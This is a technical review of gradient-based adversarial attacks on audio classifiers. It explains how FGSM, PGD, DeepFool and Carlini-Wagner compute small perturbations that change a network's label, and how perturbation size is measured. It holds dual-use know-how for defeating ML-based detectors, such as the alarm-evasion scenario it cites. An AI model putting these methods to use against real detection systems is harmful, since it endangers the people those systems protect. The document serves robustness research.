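# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on audio classifiers: success and perturbation size across convolutional, recurrent and dense architectures

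## What does a sound classifier compute, and what counts as fooling it?

A sound event classifier is a program that assigns a recording to one class from a fixed list, such as "siren", "cello" or "dog bark". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which perform many simple arithmetic steps using constants, called weights, learned from labelled recordings. An adversarial attack changes a recording slightly so that the classifier gives a wrong label, ideally without a listener noticing the change. Gradient-based attacks find this change using the derivatives of the classifier's output with respect to its input, which measure how a tiny change in each number of the recording would affect the output.

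Wrong labels have practical consequences. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues, 2019) mentions surveillance systems that detect gunfire or explosions, self-driving cars that must detect a horn, and filters that find harmful content in videos. When a filter misses such content, human moderators have to find it. *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth* (Su, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a break-in where the intruder uses an adversarial attack to keep an alarm system from detecting a forced door or breaking glass.

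In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could change an image recognition network's output with a perturbation too small to see, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. Work on audio followed slowly, partly because sound files are long. *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2019) notes that five seconds of mid-quality audio is an array of 110,250 numbers. But most audio classifiers first turn sound into a two-dimensional picture, and attacks built for images work on those pictures. Corey Kereliuk and colleagues adapted two image attacks to music genre classifiers in this way. Most research then focused on speech recognition. In 2019 Subramanian and colleagues ran the same set of attacks on five classifiers of everyday and musical sounds. The five differ in architecture, meaning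 the kinds of layers they contain and how these connect, so the study is a natural starting point for asking whether architecture matters.

### From samples to a label

One example is VGG13, the simplest of the five networks, classifying two seconds of cello. Iqbal, Kong and colleagues built VGG13 for the 2018 round of DCASE, a recurring sound recognition competition, and described it in *Stacked Convolutional Neural Networks for General-Purpose Audio Tagging* (2018).

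The recording starts as a waveform, a list of air-pressure measurements called samples. The software resamples it to 32,000 samples per second, so two seconds make 64,000 numbers, each between −1 and 1. It then takes a window of 1,024 samples (32 milliseconds) and uses a Fourier transform to compute the window's energy at each of 513 evenly spaced frequencies from 0 to 16 kHz. It repeats this every 512 samples, so two seconds give about 125 windows, or frames. Next, it pools the 513 frequencies into 64 mel bands, which are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing, and takes the logarithm of each band's energy.

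The result is a log-mel spectrogram, with 64 numbers for every 16 milliseconds of sound. Iqbal and colleagues cut it into chunks of 128 frames, just over two seconds each, and pad anything shorter. Each chunk is an array of 128 × 64, or 8,192 numbers, about an eighth as many as in the matching stretch of waveform. A five-second clip has 160,000 samples and roughly 312 frames, so it needs three chunks.

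VGG13 passes the chunk through five blocks. Each block applies two convolutional layers and then max pooling, which keeps the largest value in every 2 × 2 square and so halves both dimensions. The array shrinks from 128 × 64 to 64 × 32, then 32 × 16, 16 × 8, 8 × 4 and finally 4 × 2. Meanwhile the number of parallel arrays, or channels, grows from 64 to 512. Averaging each channel leaves 512 numbers, and the last layer forms 41 weighted sums of them, one for each class in the competition. These sums are the logits, raw scores that can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

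$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. Suppose there are only three classes, with logits of 4 for cello, 3 for violin and 0 for siren. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the label is the class with the highest probability, cello. An attacker who wants the label "violin" only has to close the gap of 1 between the cello and violin logits. When a clip has several chunks, Iqbal and colleagues combine the chunk probabilities with a geometric mean.

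Two of the five networks differ from this chain. *Audio Tagging System Using Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Jeong and Lim, 2018) describes a model, entered in the same competition, that takes 64,000 samples and computes the log-mel spectrogram inside the network. Its hop is 128 samples instead of 512, so two seconds of audio become about 500 frames, or 32,000 numbers. Subramanian and colleagues call this model dense-mel. A related model, dense-wav, applies its filters directly to the samples. Both models end by averaging eight separate softmax outputs, so they have no single set of logits, and Subramanian and colleagues had to attack the averaged probabilities instead.

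Every step from waveform to logits, including the spectrogram, has a derivative almost everywhere, so the chain rule can be used to compute how each logit changes with each of the 64,000 samples. Subramanian, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *A Study on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, a follow-up on the same models. They added a trainable array to the raw audio, ran the sum through the spectrogram step and the network, and backpropagated the error to the array.

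### What the layers do

In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. Connecting a spectrogram of 8,192 values to 512 outputs therefore takes over four million weights, and a pattern that the layer learns at one pitch does not carry over to another. *Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks for Polyphonic Sound Event Detection* (Çakır, Parascandolo and colleagues, 2017) names this as a main weakness of the early sound detectors that relied on such layers. Networks now mostly use fully connected layers at the end, to turn features into class scores.

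A convolutional layer slides small filters, often 3 × 3, over time and frequency, applying the same weights at every position. Each filter outputs a map of where its pattern occurs. VGG13's first layer has 64 filters of nine weights each, for a total of only 576 weights, excluding biases. Pooling shrinks the array between blocks, so a filter of the same size covers a longer stretch of sound in a deeper block.

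Gated convolution adds a volume control. The layer computes two convolutions of its input $X$, squeezes one of them into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$, and multiplies them element by element:

$$h(X) = (X * W + b) \otimes \sigma(X * V + c)$$

$W$, $V$, $b$ and $c$ are learned. A gate value near zero blocks a feature at that point, and a value near one lets it through. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) devised this form for text in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*. Iqbal and colleagues replaced every convolution in VGG13 with this gated form and called the result GCNN.

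A recurrent layer processes a sequence in order, combining the input at each step with its own output from the previous step, so information from early in the recording can affect what it computes later. A bidirectional layer does this in both directions. The CRNN of Iqbal and colleagues places a bidirectional layer after the convolutional blocks of VGG13. By then, five rounds of pooling have cut 128 frames to 4, so the recurrent layer reads a sequence of only four steps, one per half second. The CRNN of Çakır and colleagues pools over frequency only, so it keeps every frame and its recurrent layers run over sequences of up to thousands of steps. Because of this difference, a finding about one CRNN may not hold for the other.

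Residual and densely connected layers concern wiring more than arithmetic. Let $H_\ell$ stand for whatever layer $\ell$ computes, usually a convolution with some normalisation. A plain network sets $x_\ell = H_\ell(x_{\ell-1})$. A residual network adds the layer's input back to its output, $x_\ell = H_\ell(x_{\ell-1}) + x_{\ell-1}$, which gives the signal a way around the layer. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, replaced the sum with concatenation. Each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers side by side:

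$$x_\ell = H_\ell([x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_{\ell-1}])$$

A densely wired network with $L$ layers has $L(L+1)/2$ direct connections instead of $L$. Huang and colleagues divided their networks into several blocks and used dense wiring only within each block. Jeong and Lim used one block for the whole model, so even the last layer receives the original spectrogram or waveform.

None of the five networks uses self-attention, which became common in sound classification later. A self-attention layer computes three vectors for each position, a query, a key and a value, and outputs a weighted sum of all the values at each position. In *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the weights are the dot products of queries and keys, scaled and passed through softmax. The layer connects any two positions in a single step, whereas a recurrent layer needs as many steps as the distance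 between them. *AST* (Gong, Chung and Glass, 2021) applied this design to sound. Its model cuts a log-mel spectrogram into overlapping 16 × 16 patches (about 1,200 for ten seconds), adds a learned "classification token", and feeds that token's final state to a linear output layer. The steps before and after the network have changed little since then. *Evaluating CNN with Stacked Feature Representations and Audio Spectrogram Transformer Models* (2026) still starts from a log-mel spectrogram and ends with a linear layer, in this case with 50 output classes.

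### The word "dense"

The term "dense" is ambiguous in this literature. It can mean DenseNet, the convolutional network by Huang and colleagues that concatenates the outputs of its layers, or a fully connected layer, which several programming libraries call `Dense`. People also sometimes use it loosely for any deep network.

Jeong and Lim use two of these senses in one diagram, where "DenseNet" modules feed a "Dense" output layer. *Combining High-Level Features of Raw Audio Waves and Mel-Spectrograms for Audio Tagging* (2018), an entry to the same competition, joins two convolutional networks with "densely connected layers", which most likely means fully connected layers but could be misread as DenseNet. Subramanian and colleagues mean DenseNet when they write that they attacked "convolutional, recurrent and dense networks". Their study includes no network built purely of fully connected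 layers, so its results are not evidence about such networks.

### The recordings

All five networks were trained on FSDKaggle2018, the competition's dataset. Fonseca, Plakal and colleagues assembled it from the sound-sharing site Freesound and described it in *General-purpose Tagging of Freesound Audio with AudioSet Labels* (2018). It has 11,073 clips, each 0.3 to 30 seconds long and labelled with exactly one of 41 classes. People checked the labels of all 1,600 test clips but only 3,710 of the 9,473 training clips, so some of the labels used in training were wrong.

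Three other datasets are common in attack studies. UrbanSound8K has 8,732 clips of city noise, each up to four seconds long, in 10 classes. ESC-50 has 2,000 five-second clips of environmental sound in 50 classes. AudioSet is far larger, with over two million ten-second clips from YouTube and 527 labels. An AudioSet clip can have several labels at once, and models trained on it usually give each class an independent probability instead of a softmax share. This makes "the wrong label" less clearly defined, so a study has to specify which labels the attack must add or remove.

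### What counts as fooling

A single-label classifier $D$ maps a waveform $x$ of $m$ samples to one of $k$ labels. Subramanian and colleagues define an attack on such a classifier as a search for a perturbation $r$ such that $D(x + r) \neq D(x)$. The sum $x + r$ is the adversarial example.

On its own that inequality is too easy to satisfy, since enough noise will change almost any label. The perturbation also has to be small, and so researchers state the attack as an optimisation problem:

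$$\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x+r) \neq D(x), \quad x + r \in [-1,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid recording. The size $\|r\|$ is a proxy for audibility. Audio studies mostly report this size as a signal-to-noise ratio.

This attack is untargeted, so it succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label $t$ beforehand and succeeds only if $D(x + r) = t$. With 41 classes, this reduces the number of acceptable labels from 40 to one.

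Other researchers limit the size of the perturbation in advance. Su and colleagues, for instance, fix a budget $\tau$ that no single sample's change may exceed, and within it minimise a loss that falls as the output approaches the attacker's goal. Interpreting an attack's results requires both the perturbation size and the share of recordings whose label changes, but the size is more informative when the attack minimises it, and the share is more informative when the budget is fixed.

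Both versions of the definition compare the classifier's output after the attack with its output before, not with the correct label. So if a network already mistakes a cello for a violin, an attack that changes its answer to "cello" counts as a success. Some studies exclude such cases. For example, when Subramanian, Pankajakshan and colleagues tested adversarial examples on a new network, they counted only recordings that the network had classified correctly beforehand.

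An attacker can add the perturbation to the waveform or to the spectrogram. Changing the waveform produces a sound file directly, but after changing the spectrogram, the attacker still has to convert it back into sound. This reconstruction is approximate because a log-mel spectrogram discards the waveform's phase and most of its fine frequency detail. The spectrogram of the resulting sound may therefore differ from the one that fooled the network.

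Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and so compute its gradients. Esmaeilpour and colleagues call every other attack black-box, while Subramanian and colleagues distinguish perfect knowledge, limited knowledge (the architecture and outputs but not the weights) and zero knowledge. A gradient-based attack needs white-box access to some model, but that model can be a substitute for the target. The attacker can compute the perturbation on the substitute and then try it on the target.

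Even with full access to the classifier, an attacker cannot solve the problem as stated by following gradients. Small changes to the input usually leave the label unchanged, and when the label does change it jumps, so the derivative of $D$ is zero almost everywhere. Gradient-based attacks therefore replace the label with a quantity that varies smoothly, such as a probability or a difference between logits. Subramanian, Pankajakshan and colleagues minimise $c \cdot f(x + r)$ plus the distance between the original and altered sounds. The function $f$ falls to zero once the attack has succeeded, and the constant $c$ sets how much weight success gets relative to the size of the change.

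## How do attacks turn a model's gradient into a perturbation?

Most attacks use the loss as the smooth quantity in place of the label. Developers minimise this loss when they train a network. For a recording $x$ with label $y$, it is usually the cross-entropy, $J(x, y) = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives $y$. The loss is near zero when $p_y$ is near one and grows as $p_y$ falls. The cello from the earlier example, with a probability of 0.72, has a loss of 0.33.

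During training, software computes the derivative of the loss $J$ with respect to each weight and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each number in the input $x$. These derivatives form the gradient $\nabla_x J$. If the gradient's entry for one audio sample is 5, raising that sample by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.005.

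Both computations use backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output backwards. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is that class's probability, minus one if the class is $y$. For cello, violin and siren this gives −0.28, 0.27 and 0.01, so the quickest way to raise the loss is to lower the cello logit and raise the violin logit. Backpropagation then multiplies by each layer's derivatives until it reaches the input. In a long recurrent layer, this repeated multiplication can shrink the gradient towards zero. An untargeted attack changes the input to raise $J(x, y)$, or, if the attack is targeted, to lower $J(x, t)$ for the chosen label $t$.

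### A linear example

Networks are nonlinear, but each is close to a linear function of its input over a small enough region. A simple linear classifier with two input numbers might compute the score $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$ and output "cello" when the score is positive and "violin" when it is negative. The input (0.4, 0.2) has a score of 2, and the gradient of the score is $w = (3, 4)$ everywhere.

The smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero depends on how the attacker measures size. By ordinary Euclidean length, the shortest way to the boundary is at right angles to it, along $w$. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built their attack on this step:

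$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w = -\frac{2}{25}(3, 4) = (-0.24, -0.32)$$

Its length is 0.40, and it changes the score by −0.72 − 1.28 = −2.

Another attacker might limit the largest change to any single number, written $\|r\|_\infty$. The best perturbation then changes every number by the full allowance $\epsilon$, in whichever direction lowers the score. The score falls by $3\epsilon + 4\epsilon$, so $\epsilon$ has to be 2/7, or about 0.29. The resulting perturbation, (−0.29, −0.29), is the smallest possible by this measure, as the other one is by length. It is very slightly longer than the other one, but its largest single change is smaller (0.29 against 0.32).

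With more inputs, the small changes add up. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have an average size of $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the right direction changes the score by $\epsilon m n$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the change in score grows with $n$ while the largest change to any input stays at $\epsilon$. Three seconds of audio at 32,000 samples per second contain roughly 100,000 samples. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01 and the attacker moves every sample by 0.001. Each change shifts the score by only 0.00001, but together they shift it by 1, which is the gap between the cello and violin logits.

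Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because about half of its changes push the score the wrong way. Its typical net effect is 0.00001 × √100,000, or about 0.003. To match the aligned perturbation, the noise would have to be 316 times larger in amplitude, or 50 decibels louder.

### One step of fixed size

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the network as if it were linear and takes the max-norm step:

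$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The sign function discards the magnitude of each gradient entry, so every sample moves by exactly $\epsilon$. The attacker chooses $\epsilon$ beforehand, computes one gradient and then checks whether the label has changed. The targeted version subtracts the sign of $\nabla_x J(x, t)$ instead.

For a linear classifier, the FGSM step is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the limit $\epsilon$ raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this crude step to work on neural networks too, because engineers build layers that behave almost linearly to make them easier to train. When they applied FGSM to images of handwritten digits, with $\epsilon$ at a quarter of the pixel range, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images.

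The gradient at $x$ describes a curved function only near $x$, so a longer step may not help. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran FGSM on 50,000 photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255. Even the smallest $\epsilon$ halved the network's accuracy. Accuracy then stayed about level until $\epsilon$ reached 32 and approached zero only at 128, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets no value of $\epsilon$ fooled the network on every image. Subramanian and colleagues used FGSM as a baseline in the five-model study, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 dB.

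*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) prints the formula incorrectly, leaving out the sign function and adding $\epsilon \nabla_x J$ itself. Without the sign function, the size of the perturbation depends on how steep the loss is as well as on $\epsilon$. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists this version as a separate attack, the fast gradient value method.

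### Many steps inside a fixed bound

Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single step with a series of small ones and recomputed the gradient after each. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts at $x_0 = x$ and repeats

$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_k + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is the bound on the total change. After each step, the clip function resets any number that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value to that limit, and keeps the result within the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and took 20 steps for an $\epsilon$ of 16, which is enough steps to reach the bound and then adjust.

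The step size and the bound need separate symbols. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2022) uses one symbol for both. If its rule is read literally, the first step goes all the way to the bound, and after that each number can only be at its original value or at one of the two limits. The extra steps then can't make the fine adjustments they are meant for.

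Iteration helps most when the attacker wants a specific label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked a digit classifier with randomly chosen targets and searched for the smallest $\epsilon$ that worked for each image. FGSM reached the target for 42% of the images, with an average $\epsilon$ of 0.26, while the iterated version reached it for all of them, with an average of 0.19. Searching over $\epsilon$ in this way lets a fixed-size attack roughly minimise the perturbation.

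Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalizes BIM. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the attacker chooses any set of allowed perturbations and, after each step, moves to the nearest point in that set. When the set limits each number's change to $\epsilon$, this projection is clipping, and the update rule is the same as BIM's. When the set limits Euclidean length, the projection shortens any perturbation that exceeds the limit.

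PGD usually starts from a random point inside the bound, and attackers often repeat it from several. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations but had similar final losses, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from small image datasets, and PGD can still fail on an easily fooled network if the network's gradients are useless, which is called gradient masking.

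### Stepping to the nearest boundary

DeepFool does not bound the size of the perturbation. It repeatedly approximates the network by a linear function at the current point and takes the step shown in the worked example, until the label changes.

With more than two classes, there are several boundaries to choose from. For each rival class $k$, DeepFool divides the gap between the current class's logit and the rival's by the length of that gap's gradient:

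$$d_k = \frac{|f_k(x) - f_y(x)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f_y(x)\|_2}$$

DeepFool then steps towards the boundary with the smallest $d_k$. The class with the second-highest logit is not always the nearest. Suppose the gap from cello to violin is 1 with a gradient of length 10, and the gap to siren is 4 with a gradient of length 50. The distances are 0.10 and 0.08, so DeepFool steps towards the siren boundary.

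The linear step lands on the boundary, where the two classes tie, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the input just across. Two tied classes can each have a probability of at most 0.5, and less if other classes have any. The new label therefore tends to have a low probability, which averaged 0.35 after DeepFool in the five-model study.

### Weighing size against success

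The oldest of these attacks also minimises the perturbation, but for a chosen target. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, minimised a weighted sum of size and loss:

$$\min_r \; c\,\|r\| + J(x + r, t) \quad \text{with } x + r \text{ in the valid range}$$

They solved it with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that estimates the function's curvature from earlier gradients, and the attack is named after the algorithm. The constant $c$ multiplies the perturbation's size here, so a larger $c$ penalises large perturbations more heavily. The attacker tries several values, and the useful one is the largest that still produces the target label, although Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the smallest $c$ that works. The search is slow. On one digit classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured over four seconds per image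 for L-BFGS and 0.11 seconds for DeepFool, which also found slightly smaller perturbations.

Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum and replaced the loss. They looked for a function $f$ that is zero or less exactly when the network outputs $t$, and moved the constant to the other term:

$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + r)$$

They tried seven candidates for $f$ on digit images. With the same method of keeping pixels in range, a function of the gap between logits always reached a random target, while a function of the gap between probabilities did so only 44% of the time. When a network is confident, softmax is nearly flat, so the probabilities barely change with the input. In their measurements, the gradient of a probability-based function was about half a million times larger near the adversarial example than near the original image, so a value of $c$ large enough to start the search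 was far too large by the end.

Cross-entropy always succeeded too, but with perturbations about a quarter larger. It continues to fall after the label has changed, so part of the perturbation goes into extra confidence. The logit gap avoids this because the attacker can cut it off at a chosen point:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The inner difference is positive when another class leads, zero at a tie and negative when the target leads. Once the target leads by $\kappa$, $f$ is constant, so the optimiser can lower the sum only by shrinking the perturbation. For an untargeted attack, the difference becomes the original label's logit minus the highest other logit. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library, adds $\kappa$ to the difference and replaces negative results with zero,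 which changes $f$ only by a constant.

In the linear example with $\kappa = 0$, the attacker minimises $\|r\|^2 + c \cdot \max(2 + w \cdot r, 0)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $r = -\tfrac{c}{2}w$, which reaches the boundary at $c = 0.16$. The perturbation is then (−0.24, −0.32), the same as DeepFool's. A smaller $c$ leaves the label unchanged, and a larger one gives the same answer because $f$ is flat beyond the boundary. On real networks a larger $c$ does harm, because the first steps move quickly towards the target without limiting the perturbation's size. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest $c$ that worked, trying 20 values per image and running 10,000 steps for each.

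A larger margin $\kappa$ guarantees the target class a higher probability but requires a larger perturbation. A lead of $\kappa$ makes the target's probability at least $e^\kappa$ times that of any other class. With 41 classes, the target's probability is then at least $1/(1 + 40e^{-\kappa})$, which is 0.02 for $\kappa = 0$, 0.33 for 3 and 0.79 for 5. In the linear example, the score must fall from 2 to $-\kappa$, so the perturbation's length is $(2 + \kappa)/5$, which is 0.4 for $\kappa = 0$, 1.0 for 3 and 1.4 for 5.

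In the five-model study by Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019), *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack left the new label with an average probability of 0.71 and the original label with 0.02. An exact minimum with $\kappa = 0$ would make these probabilities almost equal, so Subramanian and colleagues either used a positive $\kappa$, which they do not report, or stopped the optimiser before it had returned to the decision boundary. They also note that the attack differed between models and used probabilities for the two DenseNets, a choice that performed badly in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

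Carlini and Wagner keep pixel values in the valid range by a change of variables rather than by clipping. They write each pixel as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(v) + 1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any $v$, and optimise $v$. For audio between −1 and 1, $\tanh(v)$ alone is enough. Esmaeilpour and colleagues print a formula that mixes the two and does not return the original input when the perturbation is zero. For example, it turns an input value of 0.2 into 0.6.

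| Attack | Size of the perturbation | Gradients per input | Usual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Fixed in advance: every number moves by ε | One | Any wrong label |
| BIM, PGD | Bounded in advance: no number moves by more than ε | Tens to hundreds | Any wrong label |
| DeepFool | Minimised, approximately | A few rounds, one gradient per class | Any wrong label |
| L-BFGS | Minimised, with weight c | Many, for several values of c | A chosen label |
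| Carlini-Wagner | Minimised, subject to a lead of κ | Up to 200,000 | Either |

All of these compute a new perturbation for each recording, whereas a universal perturbation is a single signal meant to work on many.

### From the network back to the waveform

A gradient that stops at the spectrogram shows how to change the spectrogram but not the audio. Early in 2018, researchers still disagreed about whether the gradient could be carried back to the audio. *Did you hear that?* (2018) describes the conversion from audio to spectrogram as non-differentiable and uses an attack that needs no gradients. According to *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018), an earlier gradient attack had produced adversarial spectrograms but no adversarial audio, because its developers could not backpropagate through this conversion.

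In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (*Audio Adversarial Examples*, 2018) differentiated a speech recogniser's loss with respect to the raw audio samples. *HASP* (2018) also sets out the chain rule through the window, the Fourier transform and the mel filters.

The calculation runs backwards through one frame. Let $g_b$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the log energy of mel band $b$, which backpropagation through the network provides. The derivative of a logarithm is one over its argument, so the derivative with respect to the band's energy $m_b$ is $g_b / m_b$. Each band's energy is a weighted sum of the power at each frequency $k$, with filter weights $M_{bk}$. The derivative with respect to that power is therefore

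$$u_k = \sum_b M_{bk}\,\frac{g_b}{m_b}$$

The power is $|X_k|^2$, where $X_k$ is the Fourier transform of the $N$ samples $x_n$ after multiplication by the window $h_n$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_n} = 2h_n \,\operatorname{Re} \sum_k u_k X_k\, e^{2\pi i k n / N}$$

The sum scales each frequency of the sound's own spectrum by $u_k$, then converts the result back into samples with an inverse Fourier transform. In VGG13's front end, each sample belongs to two overlapping frames, and the software adds the two contributions. $X_k$ still contains the phase that the spectrogram discards, so the attacker doesn't have to guess it.

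Dividing by $m_b$ makes quiet parts of a recording more sensitive to perturbation. If a band's amplitude is ten times lower, its energy is a hundred times lower and $X_k$ is ten times smaller, so for the same $g_b$ the gradient at the waveform is ten times larger. In a glockenspiel recording from the five-model study, the Carlini-Wagner attack did add noise to the near-silence at the end. DeepFool added little there and spread its perturbation across the spectrum, so the front end alone does not determine where the perturbation goes.

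In *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification*, Prinz and Flexer (2020) used this approach to attack a convolutional network for 12 instrument classes. They built the front end from differentiable software components, so the software could backpropagate the gradient through it automatically.

Carlini and Wagner adapted their attack to speech recognition. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) notes that they optimised the entire waveform at once because the recogniser was recurrent, so its outputs depended on earlier sound. They minimised the perturbation's squared size plus $c$ times a speech recognition loss, under a loudness limit that they lowered after each success. Replacing that loss with a margin between the target character and its rivals reduced the perturbation's average peak level from 31 to 38 dB below the recording's,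 but the quieter examples worked reliably only with the recogniser's simplest decoding method. The printed margin formula has its sign reversed, so it is zero when the target character scores below a rival.

Prinz and Flexer adapted this version to instruments. Their attack uses cross-entropy, has no $\kappa$, updates the perturbation using the sign of the gradient and stops at the first success. They call it "C&W", but it lacks the logit margin that distinguished the 2016 attack, so its perturbation sizes are not directly comparable with those of Subramanian and colleagues.

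### Changing the spectrogram first

An image attack on the spectrogram avoids the front end, but the altered spectrogram may not match any real signal. When windows overlap by half, every sample in a frame also lies in the frame before or after it. A loud frame therefore cannot sit between two completely silent ones, because all its samples would also lie in silent frames and so be zero. Image attacks change each cell separately, without preserving these links between frames.

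Corey Kereliuk and colleagues addressed this problem for music in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (2015) by adding a correction, the Griffin-Lim algorithm, to the attack loop. The algorithm combines the altered magnitudes with a guess at the phase, converts them to a waveform and computes that waveform's spectrogram. It keeps the new phase, restores the altered magnitudes and repeats, which brings the spectrogram closer to one that a real sound can have. The next attack step starts from the corrected spectrogram. The correction can undo part of the perturbation, so the attack only works with changes that survive it. Prinz and Flexer cite avoiding these restrictions as a reason to attack the waveform directly.

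Esmaeilpour and colleagues ran their 2022 attacks on spectrograms and describe a spectrogram and its signal as "bijectively convertible", meaning that each determines the other. A Fourier spectrogram that keeps its phase determines the waveform, but many arrays of the same shape correspond to no waveform. They measured fooling rates on the altered spectrograms, and the rates could be lower for audio rebuilt from them.

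## How are perturbation size and confidence measured?

Attack studies usually report how many labels changed, how large the perturbations were, and what probabilities the classifier gave before and after the attack. Researchers measure size with several formulas, so two studies that both report 40 dB may have measured different things.

### Norms and decibels

For a perturbation $r$ of $N$ samples, the two most common norms are

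$$\|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_n r_n^2}, \qquad \|r\|_\infty = \max_n |r_n|$$

The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, which grows with the number of samples as well as with their size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one sample. Dividing the L2 norm by $\sqrt{N}$ gives the root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude, the typical size of a sample. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the RMS amplitudes of the recording and the perturbation:

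$$\text{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\text{RMS}(x)}{\text{RMS}(r)}$$

Suppose a recording has four samples, (0.4, 0.3, 0, 0), and the perturbation is (0.003, −0.004, 0, 0). The perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.005, an L-infinity norm of 0.004 and an RMS amplitude of 0.0025. The recording's RMS amplitude is 0.25, which is 100 times the perturbation's, so the SNR is 40 dB.

An SNR of 20 dB means that the recording has 10 times the amplitude of the perturbation, and 50 dB means about 316 times. A difference of 6 dB is a factor of two in that ratio. If one model's average SNR is 10 dB higher than another's, its perturbations are typically about a third as large relative to the recordings.

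Power is amplitude squared, so $10 \log_{10}$ of the power ratio gives the same SNR as $20 \log_{10}$ of the amplitude ratio. Using $20 \log_{10}$ with the power ratio doubles the result in decibels. For example, a power ratio of 100,000 is 50 dB, but the mistaken formula gives 100 dB. A true SNR of 100 dB is hard to achieve in an ordinary sound file. The perturbation's RMS amplitude would be at most 0.00001, while neighbouring values in a 16-bit file are 0.00003 apart, so saving the file would round most of the perturbation away. Subramanian and colleagues report SNRs around 100 dB for one attack, which are inconsistent with their other results.

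Speech researchers often compare peaks instead. Carlini and Wagner define the relative loudness of a perturbation as

$$\text{dB}_x(r) = 20 \log_{10} \max_n |r_n| - 20 \log_{10} \max_n |x_n|$$

Their printed formula omits the absolute values, which *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (2020) includes. The relative peak loudness is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the recording, so −40 dB is a smaller perturbation than −30 dB. In the four-sample example, the relative peak loudness is −40 dB and the SNR is 40 dB, but the two can differ widely in magnitude. A recording of a single loud click might have a peak of 1 and an RMS amplitude of 0.05. If an attack moves every sample by 0.01, the relative peak loudness is −40 dB but the SNR is only 14 dB. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) nevertheless describes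 Carlini and Wagner's peak measurements as SNRs of 30 to 40 dB.

Some researchers measure the perturbation without comparing it to the recording. Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, minimise $20 \log_{10} \text{RMS}(r)$, where $r$ is the perturbation. They call this the sound pressure level, although the actual pressure depends on the playback volume. L-infinity bounds in speech studies often use the 16-bit scale, which runs to about 32,768. A bound of 100 on that scale is 0.003 on the scale from −1 to 1, and 500 is 0.015. *WaveGuard* (2021) calls a perturbation of 500 "fairly perceptible".

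### Distances on the spectrogram

Two waveforms can also be compared through their spectrograms. Log-spectral distance is the mean squared difference between the logarithms of their magnitudes. Prinz and Flexer built one of their attacks around a related measure:

$$d = \sum_w \sum_j \left( \big|S_{w,j} - S'_{w,j}\big| + \left|\log \frac{S_{w,j}}{S'_{w,j}}\right| \right)$$

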